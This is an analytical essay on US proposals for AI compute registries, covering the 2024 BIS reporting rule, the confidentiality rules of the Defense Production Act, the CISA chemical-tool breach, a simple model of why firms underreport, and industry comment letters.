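# Fear of data breaches and company resistance to compute registries

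## What compute registries collect and how the records could leak

A compute registry is a government record of who holds large amounts of computing hardware, where it is and how powerful it is. Some registries also cover how the owner guards the hardware and what it runs there. Officials want these records because training a leading AI model takes a cluster of many thousands of specialised chips, which is much easier to find and count than the software it produces. Companies that would have to file have objected to the paperwork and the prospect of regulation, among other things. They have also objected that the record itself is dangerous, because a rival or a foreign intelligence service could obtain its description of their most valuable sites. How strong that objection is depends on what the record contains and how it could leak.

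The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Department of Commerce agency that also runs export controls, published a design for such a registry in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11, 2024. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 30, 2023, had told the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from companies developing very capable AI models, and from anyone who acquires, develops or possesses a large computing cluster. BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President demand information from companies to assess whether American industry can support the national defence. The same law sets the secrecy rules for the information companies report.

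BIS had already sent a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, to the companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, models of this kind. The September proposal would have made this one-time survey a quarterly requirement.

### From an email to a questionnaire

A company would have been covered if it carried out a training run using more than 10^26 computational operations, or if it had a cluster with networking faster than 300 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second. A cluster at that speed threshold would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to complete a training run at the 10^26 threshold. Real clusters fall short of their theoretical maximum, so it would take longer. An owner with just as many chips on slower connections would not meet the cluster condition.

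BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms. The range is wide given that BIS had sent the industry a mandatory survey eight months earlier. Perhaps the agency did not want to reveal the results.

Each company over a threshold would have emailed BIS by the middle of January, April, July and October, listing the training runs and clusters it planned for the next six months. BIS would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. The company would have 14 days to resubmit an answer that BIS found incomplete, or seven days to respond if BIS only wanted clarification. A company with nothing new to report would still have to confirm this every quarter, seven times in a row, before it could stop, so one large cluster would mean nearly two years of reporting. BIS estimated that the work would take 5,000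 hours a year across all new respondents, or about 330 hours each if there were 15.

Most of the sensitive material would have come in the answers to those questions. BIS listed four topics that it had to cover, and kept the right to add others:

- current and planned training of large models, including the physical and cyber protections around it
- who owns and who holds the model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), and how the company guards them
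- the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, along with any fixes the company made
- anything else bearing on the safety or reliability of the models, or on national security

These topics concern models more than machines. The executive order required cluster owners to report only a cluster's existence, location and total computing power. An owner that also trains large models would answer the security questions too. The proposal did not specify how much BIS would ask about guards, locks and networks if an owner only rents its machines to others.

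### What a rival could use and what an attacker could use

BIS described the information in its proposal as "extremely sensitive" but did not elaborate. Competitors and attackers would look for different information in the same filing. The breakdown below of what each would look for is inferred from BIS's questions.

| Item in a filing | Use to a competitor | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs and clusters planned for the next six months | Timing and scale of the next model, and of the spending behind it | Advance notice of when a valuable target will exist |
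| Location and computing power of each cluster | How much capacity the firm has to train on or sell | Which sites are worth striking or infiltrating |
| Physical and cyber protections | Little | A description of the defences and, by omission, of the gaps |
| Who owns and holds the model weights | Partnerships and licensing arrangements | Which company to break into in order to steal a model |
| Red-team results and fixes | Weak points of a rival product, and free lessons in repairing them | Which dangerous abilities a model has, and which safeguards stand in the way |

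Some of this information is hard to keep secret anyway. A building that draws as much power as a town is hard to hide, and a foreign intelligence service would learn little from its address alone that it could not learn from a satellite picture. A rival would pay well to learn about a training run six months ahead, but that information loses its value once the model is on sale. A description of a site's defences, however, stays useful until the owner rebuilds them, which may take years. The registry would also hold these descriptions in one place, so a thief who broke into it could learn about all 15 companies instead of just one.

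So the worry about competitors is mostly about plans and capacity, and the worry about attackers is mostly about the answers to security questions. A government could reduce the worry about attackers a good deal by asking for less. Any registry needs the location and power of each cluster, but the government could check a company's defences in person and record only whether they passed.

### Breach, lawful disclosure and reuse

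A registry record can leak through theft, publication, or transfer to another official with a different purpose. Different people cause these leaks and different measures prevent them, though companies and their lawyers often mention them together.

A breach is access to a record by an outside hacker or an insider who has no authority to see it. In *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*, the law firm Hinckley Allen raised this fear with its clients, asking how the government would protect such data from foreign states, especially China, after the recent revelations about Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon, two hacking campaigns that US officials attribute to China.

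Records can be disclosed lawfully, for example through a freedom of information request, a court order or planned publication. On the page for an earlier survey, which covered the space industry, the Bureau of Industry and Security told companies that survey responses are exempt from freedom of information requests and that it releases data only in aggregate. Aggregation hides individual figures well when a total covers hundreds of suppliers, but much less well with at most 15 filers, several of which publicise their data centres anyway. If a published total covered only two firms, each could subtract its own figure to find the other's.

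Reuse happens when officials who legitimately hold a record use it for a further purpose that the company dislikes. In *US AI Industry Reporting for Duty*, Egan, Simon and colleagues told clients of the law firm Skadden that the reports could inform future export controls on AI models, most of which faced no strict controls at the time. Inside Government Contracts, a law blog for federal contractors, said the government might use the answers in procurement, to identify models secure enough for defence work. BIS described similar uses in its proposal. It wanted the information to decide which models the defence industry could safely integrate, and whether the government should step in to stimulate the development of particular types. When BIS first wrote its survey regulations, it explained in the Federal Register (2015) that it carries out these studies at the request of other agencies and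 works with them to choose which companies to survey.

Strong encryption can help keep hackers out of a registry file, but it can't stop an export-control official who is entitled to read the file. Restricting what the official does with it takes a legal limit on its use, which wouldn't stop a hacker. A company's complaint about "sensitive data" doesn't by itself show which problem worries the company. Hinckley Allen's memo, for example, discusses Chinese hackers in the paragraph directly before one about new export restrictions. A company that is more concerned about the restrictions has some reason to talk about the hackers, since an agency can hardly dispute that hacking is bad.

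### What the law promised and what it left out

Section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act strongly protects confidential company information from publication. Officials may not publish or disclose information that the government deems confidential, or that a company has asked it to treat as confidential, unless the President finds that withholding it would harm the national defence. Under the section, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, anyone who wilfully breaks this rule faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. A company that wilfully fails to report faces the same maximum penalty. The fine is trivial next to the price of a large cluster, and prison is mostly a theoretical risk for a company, though not for an official.

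The regulation that implements section 705(d), 15 CFR 702.3, goes further than the statute to protect companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) deems every survey answer confidential, even if the company doesn't request it. BIS's 2024 proposal would extend the same treatment to the quarterly reports. The President delegated the power to lift this confidentiality to the Secretary of Commerce, who delegated it to the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, the head of the agency that collects the data.

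The criminal penalty applies to wilful disclosure. An employee who hands a filing to a newspaper commits a crime, but an office that loses filings to a hacker through careless storage has not wilfully disclosed them. In 2015 BIS explained that it defined "confidential" by reference to the Defense Production Act to distinguish it from the classification of national security secrets, so the label would not trigger the strict rules on storing and handling classified papers.

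Subsection (d) offers little clear protection against other agencies reusing the records, and an old amendment makes that protection look weaker. The subsection once had a second paragraph, which covered the records of the Office of Price Stabilization, a price-control agency of the Korean War. It barred disclosure "either to the public or to another Federal agency", with exceptions for Congress and the Department of Justice. Congress removed that paragraph in 1992, and the remaining text does not mention other agencies. Lawyers could argue about equally well for or against reading "disclosed" to cover a transfer from BIS to the Pentagon. On the page where it prints the regulation, BIS promises that individual answers will not affect an organisation's eligibility for government funding, but it makes no such promise there about export controls. The funding promise is also in some tension with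 the 2024 plan to learn from the answers which models are fit for defence products.

Companies also could not protect themselves by giving vague answers, because under 15 CFR 702.4 BIS treats an answer as noncompliant if it contains only aggregate figures where BIS asked for specific ones. A non-disclosure agreement with a customer does not excuse withholding information, which matters to cloud companies that run other firms' models.

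BIS had not settled how it would hold the data. Companies were to send their quarterly notices, which included six months of plans, to an ordinary departmental email address. Their detailed answers would have followed in a form BIS had yet to prescribe, which might or might not have been much safer. BIS asked for public comment on how it should collect and store the information, which was a sensible and candid question at that stage. But a company reading the proposal in the autumn of 2024 had a legal promise that its records would not be published or shared, and no commitment to protect them from theft through measures such as isolated storage, access controls or outside audits.

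### The chemical plants' security plans

Companies that worried about theft from a government database had a real example in the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, an online system run by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Chemical plants used it to report what they held, where they were vulnerable and how they protected their sites, much like the security half of a compute registry. They filed this information under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, a federal programme to protect high-risk plants.

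CISA (2024) notified the plants on June 20, 2024 that a malicious actor had broken into the system between January 23 and 26. The intruder might have accessed the plants' initial surveys, vulnerability assessments, site security plans, personnel submissions, and user accounts. According to Dark Reading's *Threat Actor May Have Accessed Sensitive Info on CISA Chemical App*, these records covered the types and quantities of chemicals at each plant and the identities of people who might have sought access to restricted areas.

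The intruder got in through an Ivanti remote-access appliance that had several unpatched flaws. They installed a webshell, a small program that lets an outsider run commands on a machine through a web page, and returned to it several times over two days. CISA found no evidence that data had left the system. Security Affairs quotes the agency as also finding that the intruder did not get beyond the Ivanti device.

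Theft is not proven, and CISA's evidence points somewhat against it. CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* nevertheless contains the same warning of potential unauthorised access as the letters did. A careful plant manager therefore has to consider changing a security plan that somebody may have read. The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities* recounts how journalists broke the story in March, when CISA confirmed that it had taken two systems offline. CISA's letter to the plants came about five months after the intrusion. Because CISA's job is to advise everyone else on cybersecurity, BIS could not easily claim to be a harder target.

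The case makes the fear plausible but doesn't show whether it changes behaviour. One test would be whether plants filed less, or more vaguely, after learning of the intrusion. But the programme's legal authority had expired in July 2023, six months before the hack, so plants no longer had a federal duty to file. The security plans were still in the system after the law requiring them lapsed, so a company deciding what to tell a registry has to consider that its records may outlast the rule that required them.

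### What became of the survey and the rule

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, which ended the instruction behind the quarterly reports. BIS had planned to add the reporting requirement to federal regulations as section 702.7, but an August 2026 copy of *15 CFR Part 702* still ends at section 702.6. The proposal is not law, so cluster owners have no quarterly duty to report to BIS. (State and European laws are a separate matter.) Revoking the order did not repeal section 705(d), so that section should still protect the answers companies gave in the January 2024 survey for as long as BIS keeps them.

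BIS can still send another survey, because it sent the 2024 one before it had proposed any special rule for AI, and the general survey regulations are still in the code. If a company ignores a survey, BIS can issue a subpoena, and the government can then ask a federal court to order an answer. These regulations let officials take a census of large clusters when they want one, but they don't create a standing registry.

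That power rests on the Defense Production Act, which Congress keeps renewing for short periods. One extension moved the law's expiry date from January 30 to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A Senate draft dated August 2, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), would have moved it to December 11. The President signed the resulting spending bill on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026), which mentions extensions for a broad range of programmes but doesn't list this one. The extension probably survived, since the version the House took up, printed in the Congressional Record under *AGOA Extension Act*, still lists a Division B with the same title as the Senate draft. A pending bill would extend the law to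 September 30, 2031. A House committee approved that bill by 41 votes to none in April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), but by mid-August no senator had introduced a companion bill.

Congress gave the President the power to collect information for two years after the Act lapses, but it did not add a matching extension to subsection (d), the secrecy rule. Prosecutors could still pursue a leak that happened before the expiry date under the next section of the code. The text is less clear about how a filing would be protected against a leak after that date, and a company with plans to keep secret would have reason to ask about this before giving the government information.

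## How a firm that fears a leak decides what to report

The break-in at CISA made a leak easy to imagine, but a company that fears one may still file everything if holding back would cost it more. A simple model makes the comparison explicit. A company that weighs only money reports fully when

d × F + G > W + q × L

The left side is the expected cost of underreporting, and the right side is the expected cost of reporting:

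- d is the chance that the agency detects the underreporting
- F is the penalty if it does
- G is the goodwill the company loses with officials by sending a thin answer or none, even if they can't prove that anything is missing
- W is the cost of the paperwork
- q is the chance that the record leaks while the agency holds it
- L is the loss that a leak would add

The chance of a leak grows the longer the agency keeps the record. If that chance is p in any one year and the agency keeps the record for T years, the chance of at least one leak is q = 1 − (1 − p)^T.

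### A worked example

The dollar amounts and probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose a leak would cost a company $500 million, and the company estimates a 2% chance of one each year. Over five years, the chance of a leak is 9.6%, so the expected loss is about $48 million. At 1% a year, the five-year chance is 4.9% and the expected loss is about $24.5 million. Paperwork would cost much less. BIS's estimate implies 330 hours a year for each of 15 companies, which comes to about $100,000 a year per company at $300 an hour.

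Suppose also that underreporting would cost the company $10 million in goodwill and that the agency would detect it 30% of the time. Full reporting would then cost the company less than underreporting only if the penalty exceeded $127 million.

| Case | Expected loss from a leak | Penalty needed for full reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year, kept five years, 30% detection | $48.0 million | $127 million |
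| Leak chance falls to 1% a year | $24.5 million | $49 million |
| Detection rises to 60% | $48.0 million | $64 million |
| Agency keeps the record for ten years | $91.5 million | $272 million |
| Agency keeps the record for two years | $19.8 million | $33 million |

Halving the chance of a leak does more to encourage full reporting than doubling the chance of detection, because goodwill already offsets $10 million of the expected loss and the penalty only has to cover the rest. The $10,000 fine in section 705 would cover almost none of it, so unless executives worry about prison, full reporting depends on goodwill being worth about $48 million. Goodwill may well be worth that much to a company that sells to the government or needs export licences from it.

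The example assumes that a leak does as much damage in the fifth year as in the first, which is roughly right for security details but not for training plans. A company that might not survive a $500 million loss would also give it more weight than simple multiplication would.

Nobody knows p for a government registry, but basic precautions can probably lower it a good deal. In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Cybersecurity Precautions*, Moore and Barnir (2022) used a national survey of Israeli firms to estimate that four basic precautions cut the probability of a cyber incident from 69% to 21%. The same proportional cut would lower p in the example from 2% to 0.6% and the expected loss to about $15 million. A registry might benefit less, because its most likely attacker is a foreign intelligence service and basic precautions mostly stop less capable attackers. But the unpatched appliance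 at CISA suggests that some agencies have not yet taken all the basic precautions.

### Only the added loss counts

L covers only what a thief would learn from the registry and could not easily learn elsewhere. Builders of large data centres apply for permits, satellites photograph the sites, and the research organisation Epoch AI publishes estimates of their power and computing capacity. A leaked filing that only repeats those estimates adds almost no loss, however valuable the site is. The same is true of a secret that the attackers would have stolen from the company's own network anyway.

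A leak can still hurt a firm when competitors already know part of what it reveals. *Trade Secrets Law and Corporate Disclosure* (Li, Lin and Zhang, 2018) cites an earlier survey in which managers objected to handing competitors sensitive information "on a platter", even if competitors could infer some of it from trade journals and conferences. Similarly, an outside estimate of a cluster's capacity may be well off, and a leaked filing would give competitors the official figure. Satellite pictures don't show how a company restricts access to its model weights, so nearly all the loss from a leaked security plan is loss the firm would not otherwise have suffered.

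An agency's choice of questions can therefore affect what a company reports. Suppose that $450 million of the $500 million in the example comes from the security answers. Leaving out the security questions would cut the expected loss from $48 million to $4.8 million. That is less than the $10 million of goodwill at stake, so the company would answer the remaining questions even without the threat of a penalty.

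### Four ways to underreport

A company can underreport by not filing, filing partially, filing the least the wording allows, or arranging its activity to stay below the reporting threshold. It can also make the comparison item by item, so the model predicts different behaviour for different parts of the same filing.

A company has little reason to hide the location of a large site, because leaking it would add little harm and an official with a map could notice the omission. For similar reasons, a well-known company is unlikely to skip the filing. Not filing makes more sense for an owner the agency has never heard of, such as a shell company renting space in somebody else's building.

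Outsiders can't fully verify a company's computing capacity. They can estimate how much power a site draws, but not exactly how many chips of each kind it holds or what the owner will install over the next six months. Officials would probably miss a modest understatement, though they would probably catch a gross one. The model therefore predicts that companies will meet the literal requirements of the registry and reveal little more. For example, a company's six-month plan might include only the chips it has already committed to buy.

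An owner near a threshold can also avoid it legally. Under BIS's proposal, it could have built a slightly smaller cluster or used slower networking, which would have reduced performance but carried no penalty. *Size management by European private firms to minimize proprietary costs of disclosure* (Bernard, Burgstahler and Kaya, 2018) measures how much companies will sacrifice in a comparable case. It covers private firms in 12 European countries between 2003 and 2011, where disclosure duties grow once a firm passes certain limits on assets, sales and staff. Without avoidance, the number of firms should change smoothly around each limit, so a surplus just below it and a shortage just above it are signs that firms are limiting their size.

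Bernard and colleagues estimated that at least 8% of firms that would otherwise have been just above a limit stayed below it to avoid publishing an income statement. Firms that did this by holding down their assets gave up about 6.5% of those assets on average. A firm can do so by selling unpaid invoices at a discount and using the money to repay debt, which would cost about 8% of earnings. A leading AI developer probably wouldn't try to stay below a compute registry's limit, because its clusters are likely to be far over it and slower networking would hurt its training runs. A cloud company with a mid-sized cluster is more likely to try.

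Customer names are valuable to rivals and hard to find elsewhere. US securities rules require a listed company to name a customer that accounts for at least 10% of its sales if losing that customer would seriously harm it. Managers judge the harm, so they have considerable discretion over whether to name a customer. In *Strategic Non-disclosure of Major Customer Identity*, Akamah found that a sample of 3,866 firms left 42% of their major customers unnamed on average between 1999 and 2013. Akamah reports that Ellis, Fee and Thomas (2012), in *Proprietary Costs and the Disclosure of Information About Customers*, searched news archives and company filings for the names of 188 unnamed customers and found 10.

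An agency would also have trouble noticing that a cloud company had left out a customer. The model predicts that cloud companies would file partial reports, omitting some customers' names or replacing them with a description such as "a large AI developer". BIS's four topics did not include a general customer list, though the question about who holds model weights would have revealed some customer relationships.

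Security details would add the most to a company's losses if they leaked, and omissions are hard for officials to detect. A blank answer would attract attention, so the company is likely to send a description that fits any well-run site. For example, it might say that only authorised staff may enter the server hall, which is true but helps neither a thief nor the agency.

### The commitment problem

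In the model, a company decides what to report based on its own estimate of the chance of a leak. If the agency makes its storage more secure but nobody outside can tell, the real chance falls but the company reports the same things as before. The company has reason to discount the agency's promise of good security, because the company would bear most of the loss if the agency broke it.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that 15 companies each have $500 million at stake and that a breach would cost the agency $50 million in repairs and damaged reputation. Better storage that cuts the yearly chance of a leak from 2% to 1% would save the companies about $353 million in expected losses over five years, and the agency about $2.4 million. If the storage costs $10 million, it would save the companies and the agency together far more than its price, but the agency would spend more than it saves.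 Many officials would buy it anyway out of a sense of duty, but a company can't count on that, especially after a budget cut.

Before companies file, the agency needs their cooperation and has a strong reason to promise that their data will be secure. Once it has the records, it has to weigh spending on secure storage against its other expenses. A company that foresees this will doubt the promise from the start, even if the officials who made it were sincere. Section 705(d) doesn't help much, since it punishes only wilful disclosure.

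An agency can make its commitment more credible by giving companies a way to check it, such as an outside audit whose results they can read. If the government had to compensate companies after a breach, it would bear some of the loss. A fixed deletion date shortens the time the agency holds the data, if someone verifies the deletion. The most credible commitment would be not to collect security plans at all.

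### What economists know about proprietary costs

Economists have long studied the similar decision of how much a company tells investors when its competitors can read it too. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, an article in the *Journal of Accounting Research*, defines proprietary information as any information whose disclosure could change a firm's future earnings, before deducting senior managers' pay. A proprietary cost is the harm a firm suffers when competitors exploit what it has disclosed.

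Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model explains why the cost of disclosure leads firms to stay silent. Suppose managers know what their firm is worth and investors don't. If disclosure is free, the best firm will disclose so that investors don't mistake it for an average one. The best of the remaining firms then has the same reason to disclose, and this continues until only the worst is silent. If disclosure has a fixed cost, the process stops partway and the remaining firms stay silent.

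*Discretionary Disclosure* (2001) restates Verrecchia's general result that the threshold for disclosure rises with the cost of disclosing. In a simple version, firms' values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and disclosure costs 10. Firms worth less than 20 stay silent, and investors value them all at their average of 10. A firm worth exactly 20 ends up with 10 whether or not it discloses. If the cost doubles to 20, the silent group also doubles, to include all firms worth less than 40.

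Publishing a secret reveals it to rivals for certain, whereas filing it confidentially harms the company only if the record leaks. In the worked example, publication would cost $500 million and confidential filing an expected $48 million, so companies should withhold much less from a registry than from a public document. However, investors encourage public disclosure by marking down the shares of companies that stay silent, while a registry has only penalties and goodwill to encourage reporting.

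### What companies black out

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, requires listed companies to publish their important contracts. Until 2019, a company that wanted to black out a sensitive passage had to ask the SEC for permission and give it the full text. While the permission lasted, nobody could obtain the hidden passage through a freedom of information request. Companies that used this procedure gave the SEC the same secrets they hid from the public, so their behaviour is evidence about fear of publication, not fear of theft.

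*Redacting Proprietary Information at the Initial Public Offering* (Boone, 2016) examines 2,199 companies that first sold shares to the public between 1996 and 2011. About 40% of them redacted at least one contract. Those companies were younger than the rest, spent more on research and worked in more competitive industries. Redacting also cost them money when they sold their shares. New shares usually sell for less than their price at the end of the first day of trading. This gap averaged about 21% in the sample and was about seven percentage points larger for companies that redacted. Over the next three years, the companies that redacted outperformed their industry peers in profitability and sales growth, which fits the idea that they had secrets worth protecting.

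Other redactions seem to hide bad news. In *Do Firms Redact Information from Material Contracts to Conceal Bad News?*, Bao, Kim and Su measured how heavily investors were betting against a company's shares, excluding the portion of those bets unrelated to bad news. When these bets were high, the company filed more redaction requests in the following quarter and tended to perform poorly afterwards, whereas requests filed when the bets were low preceded good performance. Both kinds of company had told the SEC that disclosure would help their competitors. Verrecchia and Weber had earlier found a similar mixture in *Redacted Disclosure* (2006), with redaction more common in competitive industries and among companies making losses. Companies redacted less when issuing long-term debt, presumably because lenders charge for uncertainty.

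Some companies withhold information without following the official procedure. Saavedra (2023), in *Do firms follow the SEC's confidential treatment protocols?*, examined credit agreements that limited the borrower's capital spending and found that almost 73% omitted information. This was usually the lender's fees, which the parties had put in a separate, unpublished letter. Fewer than 1% of the agreements indicated that the borrower had asked the SEC for permission, although the SEC usually approves requests and asking is fairly cheap. Seven fee letters that Saavedra obtained implied fees of about 1.11% of the loan a year, which is large compared with the average loan spread of 2.80%.

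Companies may not have been able to get permission to redact these fees, because the SEC doesn't allow them to redact interest expense, which arguably includes fees. But Saavedra's evidence also suggests that lenders wanted to hide the fees from their other borrowers. If so, protecting the borrower from its rivals would not have solved the problem. A cloud company could be in the same position if its customer is the one that objects to appearing in a registry.

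In 2019 the SEC stopped requiring advance approval for redactions. Thompson, Urcan and Yoon (2022) found in *Do Companies Redact Material Information From Confidential SEC Filings?* that companies redacted more often afterwards, as the model predicts when oversight weakens and d falls.

### Three tests of a sincere fear

Companies can also use a plausible fear as an excuse to withhold information. They often argue that naming customers hurts them most when their competitors are private firms, which don't have to disclose theirs. Akamah found that companies with more private competitors did name fewer customers. The link was stronger among companies with highly profitable customer relationships to protect, but also among those with highly unprofitable ones to hide from shareholders. The excuse seems to work best where the harm is believable, so the CISA intrusion would strengthen the security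 argument of a company that mainly dislikes regulation.

One way to test whether a company opposes a registry because it fears theft is to offer better security and see whether its opposition falls. A company that fears theft should soften if the agency accepts outside audits, or inspects a site in person instead of asking for a written plan. If the company moves on to another objection, theft was not its only concern and perhaps not its main one. The test works only if the company believes the offer. It is more informative when the company has already said on what terms it would file, because officials can then meet those terms and see whether it does.

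Another test of an objection is whether the company publishes the same facts elsewhere. A company that announces a site's location and power supply in a press release can't expect much harm from putting them in a government file. But the comparison holds only if the level of detail and the timing match. A press release about a one-gigawatt campus doesn't reveal the number of chips, and the company chooses when to issue it, while BIS wanted plans six months ahead. Companies don't publish their full security plans, so an objection to reporting them is consistent with their practice, but this doesn't show that the objection is decisive.

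The best test of whether fear of a leak keeps firms from reporting is whether they file more after protection improves, because a full filing carries a risk and a comment letter takes little effort. Bernard and colleagues studied the reverse case, in which information became more exposed. Firms avoided crossing the limits that triggered disclosure mainly in the years after a European directive made company accounts generally available on websites. Their avoidance of the limits that triggered an audit did not follow this pattern, so a general dislike of regulation is a poor explanation.

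A researcher could test whether fear of leaks affects reporting by comparing companies' answers before and after a registry improves its security. If it does, answers about defences should become more complete after the upgrade, while answers about location stay much the same. If all answers improve equally, tougher enforcement is a likelier cause. The researcher would also need an independent estimate of what companies should have reported. Satellite pictures can help estimate computing capacity, but not security measures.

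Better protection of trade secrets can also reduce disclosure if it stops rivals from learning them in another way. Li and colleagues found that companies disclosed less about who their customers were after US state courts adopted the inevitable disclosure doctrine, which lets an employer stop an employee from joining another company where the employee would inevitably reveal trade secrets. The sample covered over 28,000 firm-years (one company in one year) between 1994 and 2010, according to Rebecca Tan of Singapore Management University. Zhang told Tan that rivals who could no longer learn secrets by hiring staff would rely more on public disclosures, so each disclosure became more harmful to the company.

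The same legal change had the opposite effect on earnings forecasts. *The effect of trade secrets protection on disclosure of forward‐looking financial information* reports that companies issued forecasts more often and for periods further ahead. The difference may arise because forecasts mostly interest investors, while customer names mostly interest rivals. For a registry, more secure storage at the agency lowers q and should encourage filing. Better security at the company could discourage filing by raising L, because the agency's copy might then be the easiest one to steal.

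## What companies told US regulators

BIS took public comments on its proposed reporting rule until October 11, 2024. It asked specifically about how often companies should report, how it should collect and store the information, and where it should set the thresholds. Comment letters are weak evidence of what companies would later file, but they show which reasons companies are willing to give in public and what terms they want. Because BIS asked about storage, a paragraph on data security may only be a response to that question.

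### Three trade associations

Three trade associations filed letters dated October 11. CCIA, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, represents computer, internet and telecommunications companies. SIIA (2024), the Software & Information Industry Association, has nearly 400 members, including AI developers and academic publishers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) represents American business in general. The table gives approximate word counts for each letter, leaving out introductions, summaries and conclusions.

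| Subject | CCIA | SIIA | U.S. Chamber of Commerce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency, workload and logistics | 400 words (58%) | 220 words (22%) | 340 words (91%) |
| Security and secrecy | 150 words (22%) | 200 words (20%) | 35 words (9%) |
| Thresholds, survey questions and coordination | 140 words (20%) | 580 words (58%) | None |

Security took up less than a quarter of each letter. SIIA's share would fall to about 15% without its request for data minimisation (collecting no more than the purpose requires), which is as much about the scope of collection as about theft. But word counts are a crude measure of companies' concerns. BIS would not have objected to secure storage, so an association could ask for it in a few words, but it had to argue at more length against BIS's estimate of the workload.

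CCIA wanted the rule to describe the security protocols that would protect the reports. It also asked for data minimisation, a safer way to submit answers than email, and an explicit statement that the reports would be exempt from freedom of information requests. CCIA wrote that these measures would "foster trust between BIS and the private sector". This was the closest any of the three associations came to claiming that better security would lead companies to report more fully, though CCIA didn't say that its members would report less without it.

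SIIA gave the most detail. It wanted BIS to keep the information in an isolated environment, with access controls and measures to stop anyone copying it out. It also criticised emailing an encrypted file and then emailing the password separately. An intruder who can read the inbox gets both the file and the password.

SIIA cited recent breaches of government-held information in support of these requests, but it didn't name any. Its footnote links to a CISA web page for a form on which software suppliers attest to their security practices, and SIIA suggested that BIS might model its own system on CISA's portal for these attestations. Less than four months earlier, CISA had told chemical plants about the intrusion into its own reporting system. That system is different from the portal, but SIIA would probably have suggested another model if it had had the intrusion in mind. Where SIIA did predict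 better compliance, it expected clearer instructions about the logistics of reporting to produce it.

Most of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's letter concerns the work that reporting would involve. The Chamber listed the people a company would have to consult each quarter, including those who run the hardware, test the models and forecast customer demand, as well as the lawyers who advise them. It raised secrecy only in the last paragraph before its conclusion, where it said the reports would contain highly sensitive information and asked BIS to make them confidential, store them securely and exempt them from freedom of information requests.

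All three associations worried that the reports could be lawfully disclosed through freedom of information requests. BIS already planned to treat the reports as confidential under section 705(d), so the associations were mostly asking it to spell out a protection it intended to give. The comments about storage and email concerned breaches, and in these CCIA and SIIA identified a real gap in the proposal.

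None of the associations asked for limits on how other officials could use the reports, although law firms were warning clients that the reports might inform export controls. SIIA came closest when it asked BIS to collect only records tailored to national defence. An association may prefer not to raise this with the agency that runs export controls.

### The argument about hours

The three associations also disputed BIS's estimate that reporting would take each company about 333 hours a year. CCIA said it "vastly underestimates" the work, and the other two also cited their members to argue that it was too low. None offered its own figure. CCIA and SIIA asked BIS to require reports once or twice a year, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for annual reports.

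Even if compliance took ten times as many hours as BIS estimated, it would cost each company about $1 million a year at $300 an hour. That is a small sum for the owner of a cluster that cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that supported the rule, likewise called compliance costs minimal next to the cost of building large models or running clusters in its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024). Companies may care more about their engineers' time than about the money, since the people who can answer BIS's questions are also building the next model.

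Workload was also easy to complain about, because BIS had published an estimate of it and any company could say the estimate was too low without revealing anything about itself. A company that mainly feared theft or regulation could have made the same complaint. So neither the space given to workload nor the paragraphs on security prove what companies' main concern was.

The letters also do not appear to be fully independent. CCIA and SIIA both recommended the same method of measuring computing power, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers. All three associations asked whether a company would have to keep reporting a cluster it had already reported. The associations may share members, drafts or both, so their agreement should count for less than agreement among unconnected groups.

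SIIA's letter discussed specific questions in BIS's earlier mandatory survey, from January 2024. For example, SIIA wanted companies to be able to explain that some safeguards belong in the application built on a model, not in the model itself. It also objected to a focus on whether a company would "pause" development. Some of SIIA's members had therefore probably received the survey, and perhaps answered it, before BIS had offered any of the storage protections SIIA was now requesting. SIIA didn't say that anyone had held back an answer because those protections were missing. But the answers are confidential, so outsiders can't check how complete they were.

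None of the three associations rejected reporting outright or said that its members would withhold data. The lack of any threat to withhold data is less reassuring, because a trade association is unlikely to announce that its members plan to break the law. Still, the associations named terms that BIS could have met, including a secure way to file, published protocols and less frequent reports. BIS never finalised the rule, so nobody learned whether meeting those terms would have ended the objections.

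### Companies writing under their own names

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and Hugging Face (2024), which hosts AI models for other developers, each published its own comment. Neither obviously belongs on BIS's list of up to 15 companies with very large models or clusters.

Mozilla (2024) wanted clearer definitions and didn't mention leaks or how BIS would store the reports. It asked at what point an idea becomes a "planned" activity that a company must report, since a start-up might have an early idea for a large model but no money to train it. Mozilla also asked what BIS would expect of a developer who contributes to an open-source project in their free time, if the project later crosses the threshold. That person may not know who started the project or what its leaders plan next.

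Mozilla asked BIS to share what it learned about cyber threats and vulnerabilities with the companies that filed reports, other AI companies and open-source developers. It also suggested questions about training data and red-team results, including tests for bias, so that the answers could inform later policy. Unlike the three associations, Mozilla raised the fear of regulation. It warned against export controls on open-source AI, though it acknowledged that the proposed rule didn't directly discuss them.

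Mozilla did not mention leaks, which fits the model of a firm weighing its losses, because a developer that publishes its models has much less to lose from a stolen filing. Letters from companies with a great deal to lose would be more informative, but those companies can avoid attention by commenting through an association, which makes their own concerns harder to identify. BIS's estimate implies that at least 96% of SIIA's members would never have had to file, so SIIA's letter may not reflect what the few likely filers cared about most.

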